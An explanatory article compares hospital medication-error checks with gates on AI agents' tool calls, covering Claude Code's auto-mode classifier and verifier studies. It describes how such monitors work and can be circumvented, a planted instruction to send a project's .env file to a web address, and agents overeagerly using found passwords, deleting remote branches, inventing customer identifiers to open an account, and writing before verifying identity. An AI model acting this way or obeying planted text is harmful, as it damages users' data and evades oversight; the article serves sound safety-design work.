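# Should AI agents verify instructions before consequential tool calls? What medication safety studies show

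## What is being checked when a nurse gives a drug and when an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software, not only by writing text. It does this with tool calls, which are requests that make a program do something, such as run a command, change a record or send a message. Most tool calls are harmless, but some are consequential actions, meaning they are hard to undo or do serious harm if wrong. Examples are deleting files, sending money and giving an outsider access to a company's accounts. A developer can require these actions to pass a check, called a gate, before they take effect.

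Hospitals have checked drug orders for decades. After a doctor prescribes a drug, a pharmacist and a nurse check it before the patient receives it, often with a barcode scanner and sometimes with a second nurse. Researchers have long measured what these checks catch. Checks on AI agents are much newer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have instead started in "auto mode", where a second AI model screens the agent's riskier actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The hospital studies can inform the design of checks on agents only if both kinds of check verify roughly the same thing.

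### The path of a dose

A drug order is a precise instruction. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which staff had to find or avoid planted errors, included this order for a patient recovering from a hip replacement: morphine hydrochloride oral solution, 10 mg/mL, 3 mg (0.3 mL) every four hours, with the hours listed.

PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety site, divides the path of such an order into four steps. In ordering, a clinician chooses the drug, dose, frequency and duration. In transcribing, which happens mostly in paper systems, a clerk or pharmacist reads and interprets the prescription. In dispensing, a pharmacist checks for allergies and interactions with the patient's other drugs, then releases the right quantity in the right form. The nurse handles the last step, administration. For the morphine, the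 nurse has to draw up 0.3 mL and not 3 mL, take it to the bedside, check that the patient matches the record, and give it. One of the planted errors in the simulation was a wristband whose name and date of birth differed slightly from the electronic record.

Nurses learn to check this last step against the "five rights". *Medication Administration Errors* (MacDowell, Cabri and Davis, 2021) lists them as the right patient, medication, time, dose and route (such as by mouth or into a vein). Nursing schools have taught them since at least the Second World War, though the patient safety organization ECRI notes that nobody can identify their origin. *The nine rights of medication administration* (Elliott and Liu, 2010) adds documentation, reason, form and response.

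Judy Smetzer of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, quoted by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), objects that the five rights "offer no procedural guidance on how to achieve these goals". Some nurses also skip some of these checks. *Evaluating nurses’ adherence to antimicrobial administration principles and associated factors* found that 57 of 92 nursing professionals in eastern Uganda checked all five rights. Of the other 35, 22 did not check the patient's identity.

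### The path of a tool call

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, that parallels the morphine example. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project. Local branches are stored on one programmer's machine, while remote branches are stored on a server that the whole team may use.

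To carry out the request, the agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them by name, and issued a command to delete every branch that matched. Without a gate, the program would have run that command immediately and returned its output to the agent, which would have gone on to the next tool call.

Auto mode sorts actions before they run. It allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because someone can review them later in the version history. Most other actions, including shell commands like the branch deletion, go to a classifier, an AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to block the action. Anthropic's design blocks this deletion because the request was vague, the action was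 destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The agent receives the refusal with a reason, so it can look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the matter goes to a human.

The five rights apply fairly well to tool calls. The patient corresponds to the target of the command, the drug to the command itself, and the dose to its scope, in this case the number of branches. The division of labour does not carry over. In the hospital, a doctor orders, a pharmacist dispenses and a nurse administers, and each gets a fresh look at the order. In the branch case, the user contributed four words, and the agent wrote the detailed order, prepared it and carried it out.

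### Three questions inside "verify the instruction"

"Verifying the instruction" can mean that an agent checks whether its action matches the instruction, whether the instruction is right, or whether it came from someone entitled to give it. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) covers all three for hospitals. It requires them to give drugs according to the orders (matching) of the practitioner responsible for the patient (entitlement) and accepted standards of practice (whether the order is right). An action can pass one of these checks and badly fail another.

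*Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places* (Manias, 2012) analyses a case in which a patient died because the dose given did not match the order. An emergency doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of intravenous phenytoin, an antiseizure drug, but the nurse read 8,000 mg. She collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines, when four would have been enough, and needed two infusion bags to hold the dose. Nobody compared the contents of the bags with the order until the patient's heart had stopped. An agent at Anthropic made the same kind of error when someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing. It tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and a classifier caught the mismatch.

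Matching does not help when the instruction is wrong. *One Dose, Two Errors* (Filice, 2016) describes an intensive care doctor who was correctly told that one of his patients had yeast in her blood. He then entered the order for amphotericin, a toxic antifungal drug, in the record of the patient in the next bed. The second patient needed dialysis, and her kidneys never fully recovered. A bedside scan would not have caught the error, because her wristband, the drug and the order would all have matched.

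Something similar happened even though the nurse had a scanner. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) describes a San Francisco nurse with an order to give 39 antibiotic pills to a 16-year-old boy. The number bothered her, but the head nurse was busy, so she scanned the first pill, and the system showed 39 as the intended dose. A pharmacy robot had already collected the tablets (38½, according to the blog Rough Type) and sent them to the ward. Both machines worked as designed, but the order was wrong.

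For a tool call, a user might tell an agent to reset a project to its last saved version, having forgotten about a day of unsaved work. The obvious command would do exactly what the user asked and destroy that work. Anthropic now gives the classifier the current state of the project before such a command runs, so the classifier at least has information about the unsaved work the user forgot.

Entitlement is the hardest of the three to see from the bedside. In a 1966 field experiment, reviewed in Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had a stranger telephone 22 nurses on night duty. The caller gave his name as Dr Smith and ordered 20 mg of a drug whose label set a daily maximum of 10 mg. Hospital rules forbade acting on telephone orders. Twenty-one nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them (the drug was a placebo), and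 only one asked who the caller was. In a 1977 version by Rank and Jacobson, the caller used the name of a real physician, the drug was familiar and the nurses could consult colleagues. In that version, 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Three conditions changed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. Hofling's experiment was also not a clean test of entitlement, because the dose was wrong too, and about half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that it was above the maximum.

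An agent can encounter an unauthorized instruction, like Dr Smith's, in the material it reads. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to send the project's `.env` file, where programmers commonly keep passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation", which the user never requested. Delegation creates a less obvious version of the problem. When an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so it looks fully authorized whether or not the user wanted it. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when an agent delegates.

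An approval can also be genuine and still not cover the action. Amphotericin at that hospital required a specialist's consent. The doctor phoned the specialist, described the right patient and got consent, but then typed "infectious disease approval obtained" into a free-text box on the wrong patient's order. The pharmacy took his word. Anthropic found much the same pattern when it examined wrong actions that the classifier had let through. In most of them, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but accepted something like approval from earlier in the session without establishing that it covered this action. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), which is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

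### Three kinds of gate

The simplest check compares the action with a record. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) describes a check of this kind. The nurse scans the drug package and the patient's wristband, and software compares both with the electronic prescription and raises an alert if they disagree. Studies have found substantially fewer errors with barcode scanning, at least where nurses use it as intended. The comparison involves no judgment, so it is fast and consistent, but it cannot detect an error in the prescription itself. A list of permitted commands works the same way for an agent.

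Another kind of gate brings in a second judge. On a ward this is the double check, in which two nurses verify the key details before the dose. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that the name covers different practices. In an independent check, nobody has told the second nurse what the first one found, while in a primed check the second nurse already knows at least part of what to expect. Whether double-checking reduces errors is still in dispute. A judge can notice things that no record lists, for instance that 32 vials is a strange number. Auto mode's classifier is a gate of this kind.

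Another gate is to ask the person in charge, as when a nurse phones the prescriber or an agent stops and asks its user. This is the only gate that involves someone who knows what the instruction was supposed to mean, but it fails when that person is busy or answers without checking.

Real systems combine these checks. Auto mode starts with a list, sends the remaining calls to a judge, and asks the user if the judge keeps rejecting calls.

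### Why an agent acts wrongly

What a gate has to catch depends on why the action went wrong. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons.

An overeager agent works toward the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. A milder form of this behaviour occurs in hospitals. Manias attributes the phenytoin nurse's persistence to a helpful instinct, "this is unusual, but I'll just get it done", and wants clinicians to replace that instinct with doubt. But the nurse believed she was following the order, whereas an overeager agent exceeds its instructions.

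An agent's honest mistakes have the closest counterpart in medicine. An agent may treat a shared resource as a private test copy, or someone else's branch as its own, much as a doctor may open the wrong patient's record. Medication gates exist to catch this kind of error, and Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch both honest mistakes and overeagerness.

Planted instructions, or prompt injection, are commands that an attacker hides in a web page, a file or a tool's output. The closest parallel in the hospital literature is Hofling's caller, who was invented for an experiment. Wards do not ordinarily receive many forged orders, so studies of everyday medication errors are of little use for understanding this threat.

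The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account of building auto mode that it tests every model for this but was not seeing it in practice. Some nurses have murdered patients, including one in Germany who was convicted of 85 murders. A double check relies on both people wanting to find the error, so its success rate under that condition doesn't show how well it would work against a colleague who wanted to kill the patient.

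### Differences that could break the comparison

A second check takes another nurse's time, often when the ward has none to spare. Auto mode's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies meter use) per tool call, and Anthropic has stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on its main plans for them. Much hospital advice on double-checking is about rationing it, and may not apply where checks are this fast and use so few resources.

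Checkers that are cheap to run may share the flaws of what they check. The classifier that screens Claude's actions is itself a Claude model, so both could make the same misreading. Nurses also share blind spots from common training and ward habits, and Zhao and colleagues add that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. It is not obvious whether two nurses are more alike than Claude and its classifier.

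Deception is a greater concern with agents than with nurses on a ward. An agent's explanations can mislead a checker even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic gives the example of an agent asserting that a target "is definitely agent-owned". The classifier therefore never sees the agent's own prose. An independent check by a second nurse is somewhat similar, but no hospital asks that nurse to ignore everything the first one says.

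Many of an agent's actions are easy to reverse, whereas nobody can take back a drug once it is in a vein. Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, with an overwritten scratch file at the bottom and something like the leak of a company's entire source code at the top. A gate for agents can therefore let some actions through and leave any damage to be repaired afterwards, an option the nurse lacks.

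Finally, a nurse or a scanner has a written order to compare the dose with because, with narrow exceptions, the Code of Federal Regulations requires an authorized practitioner to document and sign every drug order. The instruction "Clean up old branches" didn't specify which branches, how old, or on which machine, so the agent filled in those details itself. A check that compared the deletion with the agent's own plan would have found that they matched. Anthropic therefore instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

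## Deciding which actions need a check

A check is worth running when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs. For a single action, the value of a check is

p·d·H − c − (1−p)·f·w

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions that the check catches, and H is the harm that a wrong action does if it goes through. The check costs c to run. It also stops or questions a fraction f of the correct actions, and each of these false alarms costs w in lost time or abandoned work.

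### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong. An AI model checks each action for one cent, catches 89% of the wrong ones and stops 0.4% of the correct ones. Each false alarm costs $1. Checking then costs about 1.4 cents per action, including false alarms, and saves money once H, the cost of a wrong action, exceeds about $16.

Suppose instead that a person approves each action, taking ten seconds at $100 an hour, which costs about 28 cents. If the person catches 13.6% of the wrong actions, approval is worth its cost only when H exceeds about $2,040, even ignoring false alarms. Both catch rates come from an experiment in which Anthropic tested people and its classifier on the same planted commands. The person's threshold is about 130 times higher than the classifier's because approval costs 20 times as much and people catch fewer wrong actions.

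The threshold is inversely proportional to both p and d. The table gives the smallest harm at which each check is worthwhile, using the same costs as above.

| Check | 1 in 100 wrong | 1 in 1,000 wrong | 1 in 10,000 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that catches 89% | $1.57 | $16 | $157 |
| Model that catches 50% | $2.79 | $28 | $280 |
| Person who catches 95% | $29 | $292 | $2,920 |
| Person who catches 13.6% | $204 | $2,040 | $20,400 |

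Even a mediocre model check is well worth running on any action that would take an hour to repair if it were wrong. Adding human approval after the model check is harder to justify, because the model has already removed most of the wrong actions. On these figures, about 1 in 9,000 of the actions that pass the model check is still wrong. If the person catches 13.6% of the errors the model missed, a ten-second approval is worthwhile only when a wrong action would cost more than about $18,500. Some mistakes would cost far more than that, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

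False alarms can make up most of the cost of a check. If each one halted an overnight job and cost $50, the model check would be worth running only when a wrong action would lose more than about $236. This is why auto mode returns a refusal to the agent and lets it continue. According to Anthropic, a false alarm then usually means one retry.

The hardest number to establish is p, and hospital studies show how far off an estimate can be. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking. One was a 1992 trial on three wards of a geriatric unit, where the recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. At that difference, about 1,160 double checks prevent one error. Only 1% to 4% of administration errors do harm, so if the prevented errors were typical, it would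 take about 29,000 to 116,000 checks to prevent harm to one patient.

But that trial relied on chart reviews and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. In other research cited in the same review, the error rate was 20% to 25% of doses, about 70 times as high. Different definitions of an error may explain part of that gap. If the true rate were 20% and a second nurse prevented the same share of errors, it would take 430 to 1,700 checks to prevent harm to one patient. A developer who estimates an agent's error rate from the incidents that users report could be wrong by a similar factor.

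### How hospitals choose

The best-known method in hospitals selects on H alone, so it doesn't require an estimate of p. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) publishes a list of "high-alert" drugs, which are especially likely to do serious harm when used in error. ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) adds that mistakes with these drugs may or may not be more common than with others. The list began with six drugs in 1989, and its 2024 addition was based on expert consensus, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP expands high-alert drugs list*.

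That addition was injected tranexamic acid, which controls bleeding. Staff had confused its vials with similar-looking vials of other drugs, most often anaesthetics. According to ISMP, about 50% of patients die when someone mistakenly injects it around the spinal cord. A death rate that high justifies some safeguard, even if we don't know how often the mistake happens.

Hospitals can use safeguards other than a check by a second nurse. In June 2019, ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* advised them to use such checks "judiciously", and explicitly not for every high-alert drug, vulnerable patient or risky task. Independent checks take time, and lack of time was a recurring problem in studies of failed checks. ISMP concluded that a few checks at the most vulnerable points would work much better than many checks.

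ISMP wants a hospital to ask where an error would do most harm, what the check is meant to catch, whether a second person is the best way to catch it, and what other safeguards cover the same risk. A barcode scan is more reliable for confirming the patient, drug and dose, but a second nurse may be the better choice for catching a wrongly programmed infusion pump. In one of ISMP's examples, a nurse recalculates a cancer patient's body surface area after the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have already calculated or confirmed it, but nobody checks that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the right cycle. After so many checks, the formula's p is tiny for another recalculation.

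The formula treats each check as separate, so it leaves out the argument about time, which concerns d. ISMP thinks that each additional check makes the others worse. This is plausible, but in a 2001 study included in ISMP's own summary, Grasha and colleagues planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and checkers caught 95% of them regardless of workload or time on shift. That result may not hold on a ward, where the second nurse has patients of her own.

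For agents, this reason for rationing checks applies much more to human approval than to checks by a model. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's catch rate stayed flat as sessions got longer.

### Whether the evidence supported "judicious" checks

Two months after ISMP gave its advice, Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not support recommendations about "how, if or when" hospitals should double-check. They rated only three of the 13 studies they reviewed as good. Of those three, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant association, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. No study measured harm to patients. An earlier review of research published before October 2010 found only three quantitative studies.

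ISMP responded in September 2019 with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It pointed out that all seven studies that compared error rates favoured double-checking, and that only two limited the checks to the riskiest drugs, as ISMP recommends. On this view, a review of mostly indiscriminate checking could not discredit selective checking.

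Selective checking had hardly any evidence behind it. One of the two studies of it was a trial covering 5,238 insulin injections. Once the researchers allowed for repeated injections by the same nurse, the difference in errors with and without double-checking could have been due to chance. They had also counted errors by anonymous self-report where nurses double-checked and by chart review where they did not, which probably made double-checking look more effective than it was.

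The count of seven is also less solid than it sounds, because it includes a study of 12 rural hospitals in which 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 after a single check. These numbers are too small to settle anything, but they are hard to read as support for double checking. ISMP's advice was a sensible inference from severity and workload, but nobody had properly tested it.

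Later studies have not settled whether selective checking is enough. *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026) surveyed 89 Italian units about double-checking during drug preparation. Units that checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug (95% confidence interval 2.11 to 18.6). The checking may not explain this difference, because units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug. The errors were also self-reported, and units that choose carefully which drugs to check may report more of their errors. In Sydney, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked without a rule requiring it.

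### How agent systems choose

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers read-only tools and anything the user's own rules allow, and the second covers edits to files inside the project. Everything else falls into the third tier and goes to the classifier. Auto mode suspends broad permissions in the first tier, such as a rule that lets the agent run any Python script, because otherwise the commands most capable of doing damage would never reach the classifier.

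Anthropic also limits detailed checking within the third tier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about every action in that tier, then reasons at length only about the actions it flags.

The closest thing to a high-alert list for agents is in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which lists the actions the classifier blocks by default. These include mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live production systems and sending sensitive data to outsiders. Like ISMP's list, it has grown, with several groups of actions added over successive versions.

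Many of its entries depend on circumstances rather than on the name of a command. For example, the version-control tool Git lets programmers "amend" their latest commit, or saved set of changes. The classifier blocks this if the commit dates from before the session or if the agent has already shared it with the team, because amending it could then overwrite work that other people rely on. The agent may still reword the description of a commit it made during the session. Similarly, deleting a file is more serious if it existed before the agent started work. Circumstances also matter in hospitals, where tranexamic acid is routinely injected into a vein but is often fatal if injected near the spinal cord. However, a drug's name narrows down the danger more than a Git command's name does, because the same command can be trivial or disastrous.

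Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a more general scheme that classifies actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action) and impact (how much damage it does if wrong). A rule-based gate then blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. They argue for this design but don't measure how well it works.

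Reversibility and impact both help estimate H in the formula. If someone can undo an action, H shrinks to the cost of the repair plus whatever damage occurs before anyone notices. For example, a team can roll back a faulty update to a payment system in a minute, but the rollback doesn't reverse the payments that went wrong in the meantime.

Sorting actions one at a time can miss danger because steps that look safe individually can be harmful together. An agent could write a harmful script as an ordinary project file, which Claude Code would not check, and then run it. To address this, Anthropic has the classifier judge the script's contents when the agent tries to run it, and treat a chain of linked commands as one action.

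### Checking every step

Instead of selecting which actions to check, a system can check them all. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured what happened when a model did this in *The Verifier Tax*. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs in which an agent talks to a customer (played by another model) and changes records through tools. They tested 50 airline tasks, such as changing a reservation, and 115 retail tasks, such as managing an order. The agents ran on two small models with freely available weights, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

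The researchers compared three designs. In the simplest, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. In the second, called Triad, one model took turns as a planner, an actor that proposed the next step, and a verifier that approved or rejected it with a reason. The third, Triad-Safety, added the company's rules to the verifier's prompt. After a rejection, the actor could try again, up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the system accepted the last proposal anyway so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 episodes, fewer than 1.5% of those with a verifier, but in real use it would make little sense for a check to let an action through after three rejections.

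Each design attempted each task three times with each model, for 2,970 episodes in all. An episode counted as a success if the final records were correct. It counted as a safe success if the agent had also verified the customer's identity before changing anything, got explicit confirmation for irreversible steps, and invented no identifiers. The table gives the success rate, with the safe success rate in brackets.

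| Model and tasks | No verifier | Triad | Triad-Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

The verifier hardly changed how often the agents succeeded, and it made few of the successes safe. The clearest improvement was for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, where safe successes rose from 1 in 150 episodes to 8 with Triad and 7 with Triad-Safety.

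Yet the verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals. Sah and colleagues attribute the contrast to poor recovery, and report that the agent failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of interventions. Their breakdown suggests that a rejection alone is less damaging than that figure implies. Episodes with no rejection and no tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, whether safely or not, compared with 18.7% for episodes with only a rejection and 7.7% for episodes with both a rejection and a tool error.

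Another possible explanation is that the verifier was instructed to approve any tool that searches for data, because agents identify customers by searching. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this, and the agent gained access to an account. A verifier following its instructions would have approved the same search. Invented identifiers were by far the most common violation for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, appearing in 93.7% of episodes, so the exemption may have covered the step that most needed checking.

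Claude Code would send a customer lookup like this to its classifier. But the classifier never receives the results of tool calls, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, the classifier can't detect whether an agent looked up a job number or invented it.

The 93.7% figure warrants some caution. An automated script labelled the violations, using a definition that covered any identifier "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Taken literally, this definition could include an order number the customer had typed correctly. The second auditor was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models being tested.

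On airline tasks, adding a verifier mostly delayed completion. GPT-OSS-20B without a verifier had completed 16.0% of tasks by the fifth turn, compared with 10.7% for Triad and 9.3% for Triad-Safety. By the fifteenth turn, all three were within about two percentage points. In a separate run on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success from 3.2% to 5.2%. Limits of up to 80 turns brought no further gain, and safe success stayed near zero. These tests varied the turn limit, not the length of the tasks, so they don't show how a verifier affects jobs that need hundreds of steps.

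Episodes with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without. Some of the extra tokens went to the planner, but no design had a planner without a verifier, so the results don't show how many each one added. Token use grew faster in the heaviest episodes than on average. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the 95th percentile rose from 129,000 tokens to 355,000 with Triad. Larger models may recover better from a rejection, as Sah and colleagues note, and a stronger verifier could supervise a cheaper agent.

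In the formula, d should be the share of wrong actions that never take effect. The 94% counts proposals instead, so an agent that is blocked three times for breaking a rule and succeeds on the fourth try adds three catches and one miss. For the invented identifiers, Sah and colleagues propose a check that requires no judgment, in which software rejects any identifier that has not appeared in the result of an earlier tool call.

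## Matching the action against a record

Bedside barcode scanning is a much older check of the same kind as the one Sah and colleagues propose for identifiers. Studies of it are the best available guide to how much a gate can achieve just by comparing an action against a record.

### What the scanner compares

The hip patient's morphine order is for 3 mg, or 0.3 mL of a 10 mg/mL solution, every four hours. At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband, and the software opens that patient's record. The nurse then scans the bottle. Its barcode identifies the product as morphine oral solution of a particular strength, and the software checks the record for a current order for that product. Many systems also compare the time with the schedule. If everything matches, the nurse gives the dose and the software logs it.

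The scan triggers an alert if, for example, the wristband belongs to a different patient, nobody ordered the drug for this patient, or the last dose was too recent. The hospital needs an electronic administration record to compare the scan with, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evidence briefings on interventions to improve medication safety* (2021). In a 2014 survey of 325 US hospitals, 93.7% reported using barcodes this way.

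The scan takes place before the nurse measures the dose. If she draws up 3 mL of morphine instead of 0.3 mL, she gives ten times the dose from the right bottle to the right patient, and no alert appears. Some systems ask the nurse to type in the amount, but a nurse who misreads the syringe will type what she thinks she drew. With an infusion pump, the scan likewise confirms only the bag. The nurse then sets the rate by hand, and the software doesn't receive that rate unless the hospital has linked its pumps to the record. A scan also cannot detect a wrong order, as the cases of the amphotericin and the 39 antibiotic pills showed.

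*Pitfalls of a Drug-Dispensing Audit Support System* (2025) describes a machine in a Japanese hospital pharmacy that identifies tablets by the barcode on the blister pack and counts them by weight. Machines of this type sometimes warn of a wrong drug or quantity when both are right.

A scan also checks only the item scanned. HealthDay's *Pharmacy bar code system cuts dispensing errors* reports that when staff at one pharmacy scanned every dose, the dispensing errors that the system was meant to catch fell by 93% to 96%. When they scanned one dose to stand for several of the same drug, those errors fell by only 60%, and the potentially harmful ones rose 2.4-fold. A gate that checks only the first of 50 deletions before allowing them all would have the same weakness.

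### The Boston study

In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, Poon, Keohane and Yoon (2010) reported the best-known test of barcodes at the bedside. They compared units in an academic medical center in Boston before and after the units adopted barcodes. Observers recorded 6,723 administrations without barcodes and 7,318 with them. The researchers counted early and late doses separately from other errors, and two clinicians judged which errors could have harmed the patient. The team also reviewed 3,082 transcriptions, in which staff copy a doctor's order into the administration record.

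| | Without barcodes | With barcodes | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors other than timing | 11.5% of doses | 6.8% | −41.4% |
| Potentially harmful errors other than timing | 3.1% of doses | 1.6% | −50.8% |
| Transcription errors | 6.1% of transcriptions | 0% | −100% |

Timing errors fell by 27.3%, but potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

The system prevented about one non-timing error for every 21 doses, and one potentially harmful error for roughly every 65. In the geriatric trial, it took about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error. We can't use these figures to tell which check is better, because the Boston team watched nurses at work instead of relying on charts and incident reports.

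The 41% reduction in non-timing errors is close to d in the previous section's formula, the share of wrong actions that a check stops. It is an estimate for the system in everyday use, so it includes errors that no scan could detect and any doses that nurses gave without scanning.

Nobody assigned units to the system at random, so other changes at the hospital over the same period could explain part of the improvement. Observers could also see whether a nurse had a scanner, which may have influenced what they recorded. The clinicians judged only potential harm, so the study doesn't show how many patients actually avoided injury.

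It is also hard to say how much of the benefit came from scanning, because the hospital combined barcodes with computerized ordering and an electronic administration record. Transcription errors disappeared because orders went straight into the record and no longer had to be copied. Scanning didn't cause that improvement but does depend on it, since a scan against a miscopied order would enforce the mistake. Poon and colleagues add that the results required significant changes in how staff worked.

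*Implementation of bar-code medication administration to reduce patient harm* (Thompson, Swanson and Cox, 2018) also reports fewer administration errors after a hospital introduced barcodes. Like the Boston study, it is a before-and-after comparison, so it has the same main weakness.

### Why a later review found less

Tan, Bingham and Tong (2025) reached a much less favorable conclusion in their systematic review. Only four studies met their criteria. Two gave weak evidence that barcodes reduce some kinds of administration error, and one gave moderate evidence. The fourth gave weak evidence that barcodes make wrong-time errors more common, whereas timing errors had fallen in Boston. Some of the reported effects were minimal.

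The difference arises mainly because the review left out hospitals with unit-dose dispensing, the system used in Boston. In these hospitals, the pharmacy sends each dose in its own labelled packet, so scanning the packet confirms both the drug and the amount. Elsewhere, the nurse may take tablets from a box, and scanning the box doesn't show how many she took.

Unit-dose dispensing may also prevent errors by itself. When a hospital introduces it together with scanning, as in Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration*, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Tan and colleagues excluded such hospitals to isolate the effect of the barcode, which left them very few studies. They call for larger studies, especially of dosage errors.

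"Weak evidence" here refers to how far the studies can be trusted, not the size of the effect. The Boston study would also be rated lower because it wasn't randomized. So the review doesn't contradict the Boston result, but it makes it risky to expect a 41% reduction in a hospital that supplies drugs differently. Most of the research in favour of barcodes comes from the United States, according to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (2025), the plan for a study at three British hospital trusts.

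Figures from a hospital pharmacy fit the idea that barcodes are better at identifying a drug than at checking its amount. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (2025) reports that wrong-drug errors fell by 57% and wrong-dose errors by 43% after the pharmacy adopted barcodes. However, errors of all types affected only 0.0063% of items before the change, and dispensing a drug in a pharmacy is a different task from giving it at the bedside.

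A developer can build something like a unit dose into an agent's tools. A tool that refunds one order in full takes only an order number, so a gate that confirms the number also confirms the amount. A general payment tool, like the box of tablets, leaves the amount open. A tool that deletes one named branch per call is easier to check than one that deletes every branch whose name matches a pattern.

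### A fixed rule for an agent at a bank

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate of this type on a simulated bank's customer-service agent. The benchmark had 97 tasks, such as disputing a transaction or closing an account. The AI model DeepSeek-v4-Pro played the customers, and in the test of the gate it also played the agent.

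The rule applied to writes, which are tool calls that change something, such as submitting a transaction or changing a customer's email address. If the agent attempted a write before it had verified the customer's identity, software intercepted the call and returned a message instructing the agent to verify first. The agent was otherwise unrestricted.

With the gate, none of the 467 writes came too early. Without it, 1.4% of writes did, spread over 4.3% of tasks (4 of 93). At that rate, 467 writes would include six or seven early ones. The software guarantees zero early writes if it works, so it is more interesting that the rule apparently did not get in the agent's way. The agent completed 49.0% of tasks with the gate and 46.2% without it, a difference well within the noise, since each task ran only once per design. The average cost of a task rose from 0.9 cents to 2.2 cents with the gate,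 partly because some conversations became longer.

The researchers had also built this requirement into a different agent, where it failed. In that design, software tracked the stage of the conversation (greeting, verification, planning, execution and so on) and sent the agent back if it reached execution without having verified the customer. If the software misidentified the stage, an early write could get through. Early writes occurred in 4.4% of tasks, about the same as with no gate, and the agent completed only 20.0% of tasks. Part of the drop in completion probably came from the design's limits on which tools were available at each stage.

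The failed version is like scanning a wristband at the start of a nurse's round, then relying on her schedule to know which bed she has reached. The version that worked checked the write itself, much as a bedside scan checks the dose.

The experiment tested the gate on a model that rarely needed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, another model in the study, made an early write in 41.7% of tasks. Adding written procedures to its instructions cut this to 15.6%, but task success also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. Lim and colleagues did not test the gate on Haiku, where it would have intervened far more often and any damage to task success would have been easier to detect.

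The error rate also depended heavily on which model played the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash made early writes in 32.0% of tasks when the customer was the weaker model GPT-4o mini, and in 10.4% when it was DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A developer who uses simulated customers to estimate p, the chance that an action is wrong, could therefore be off by a factor of three.

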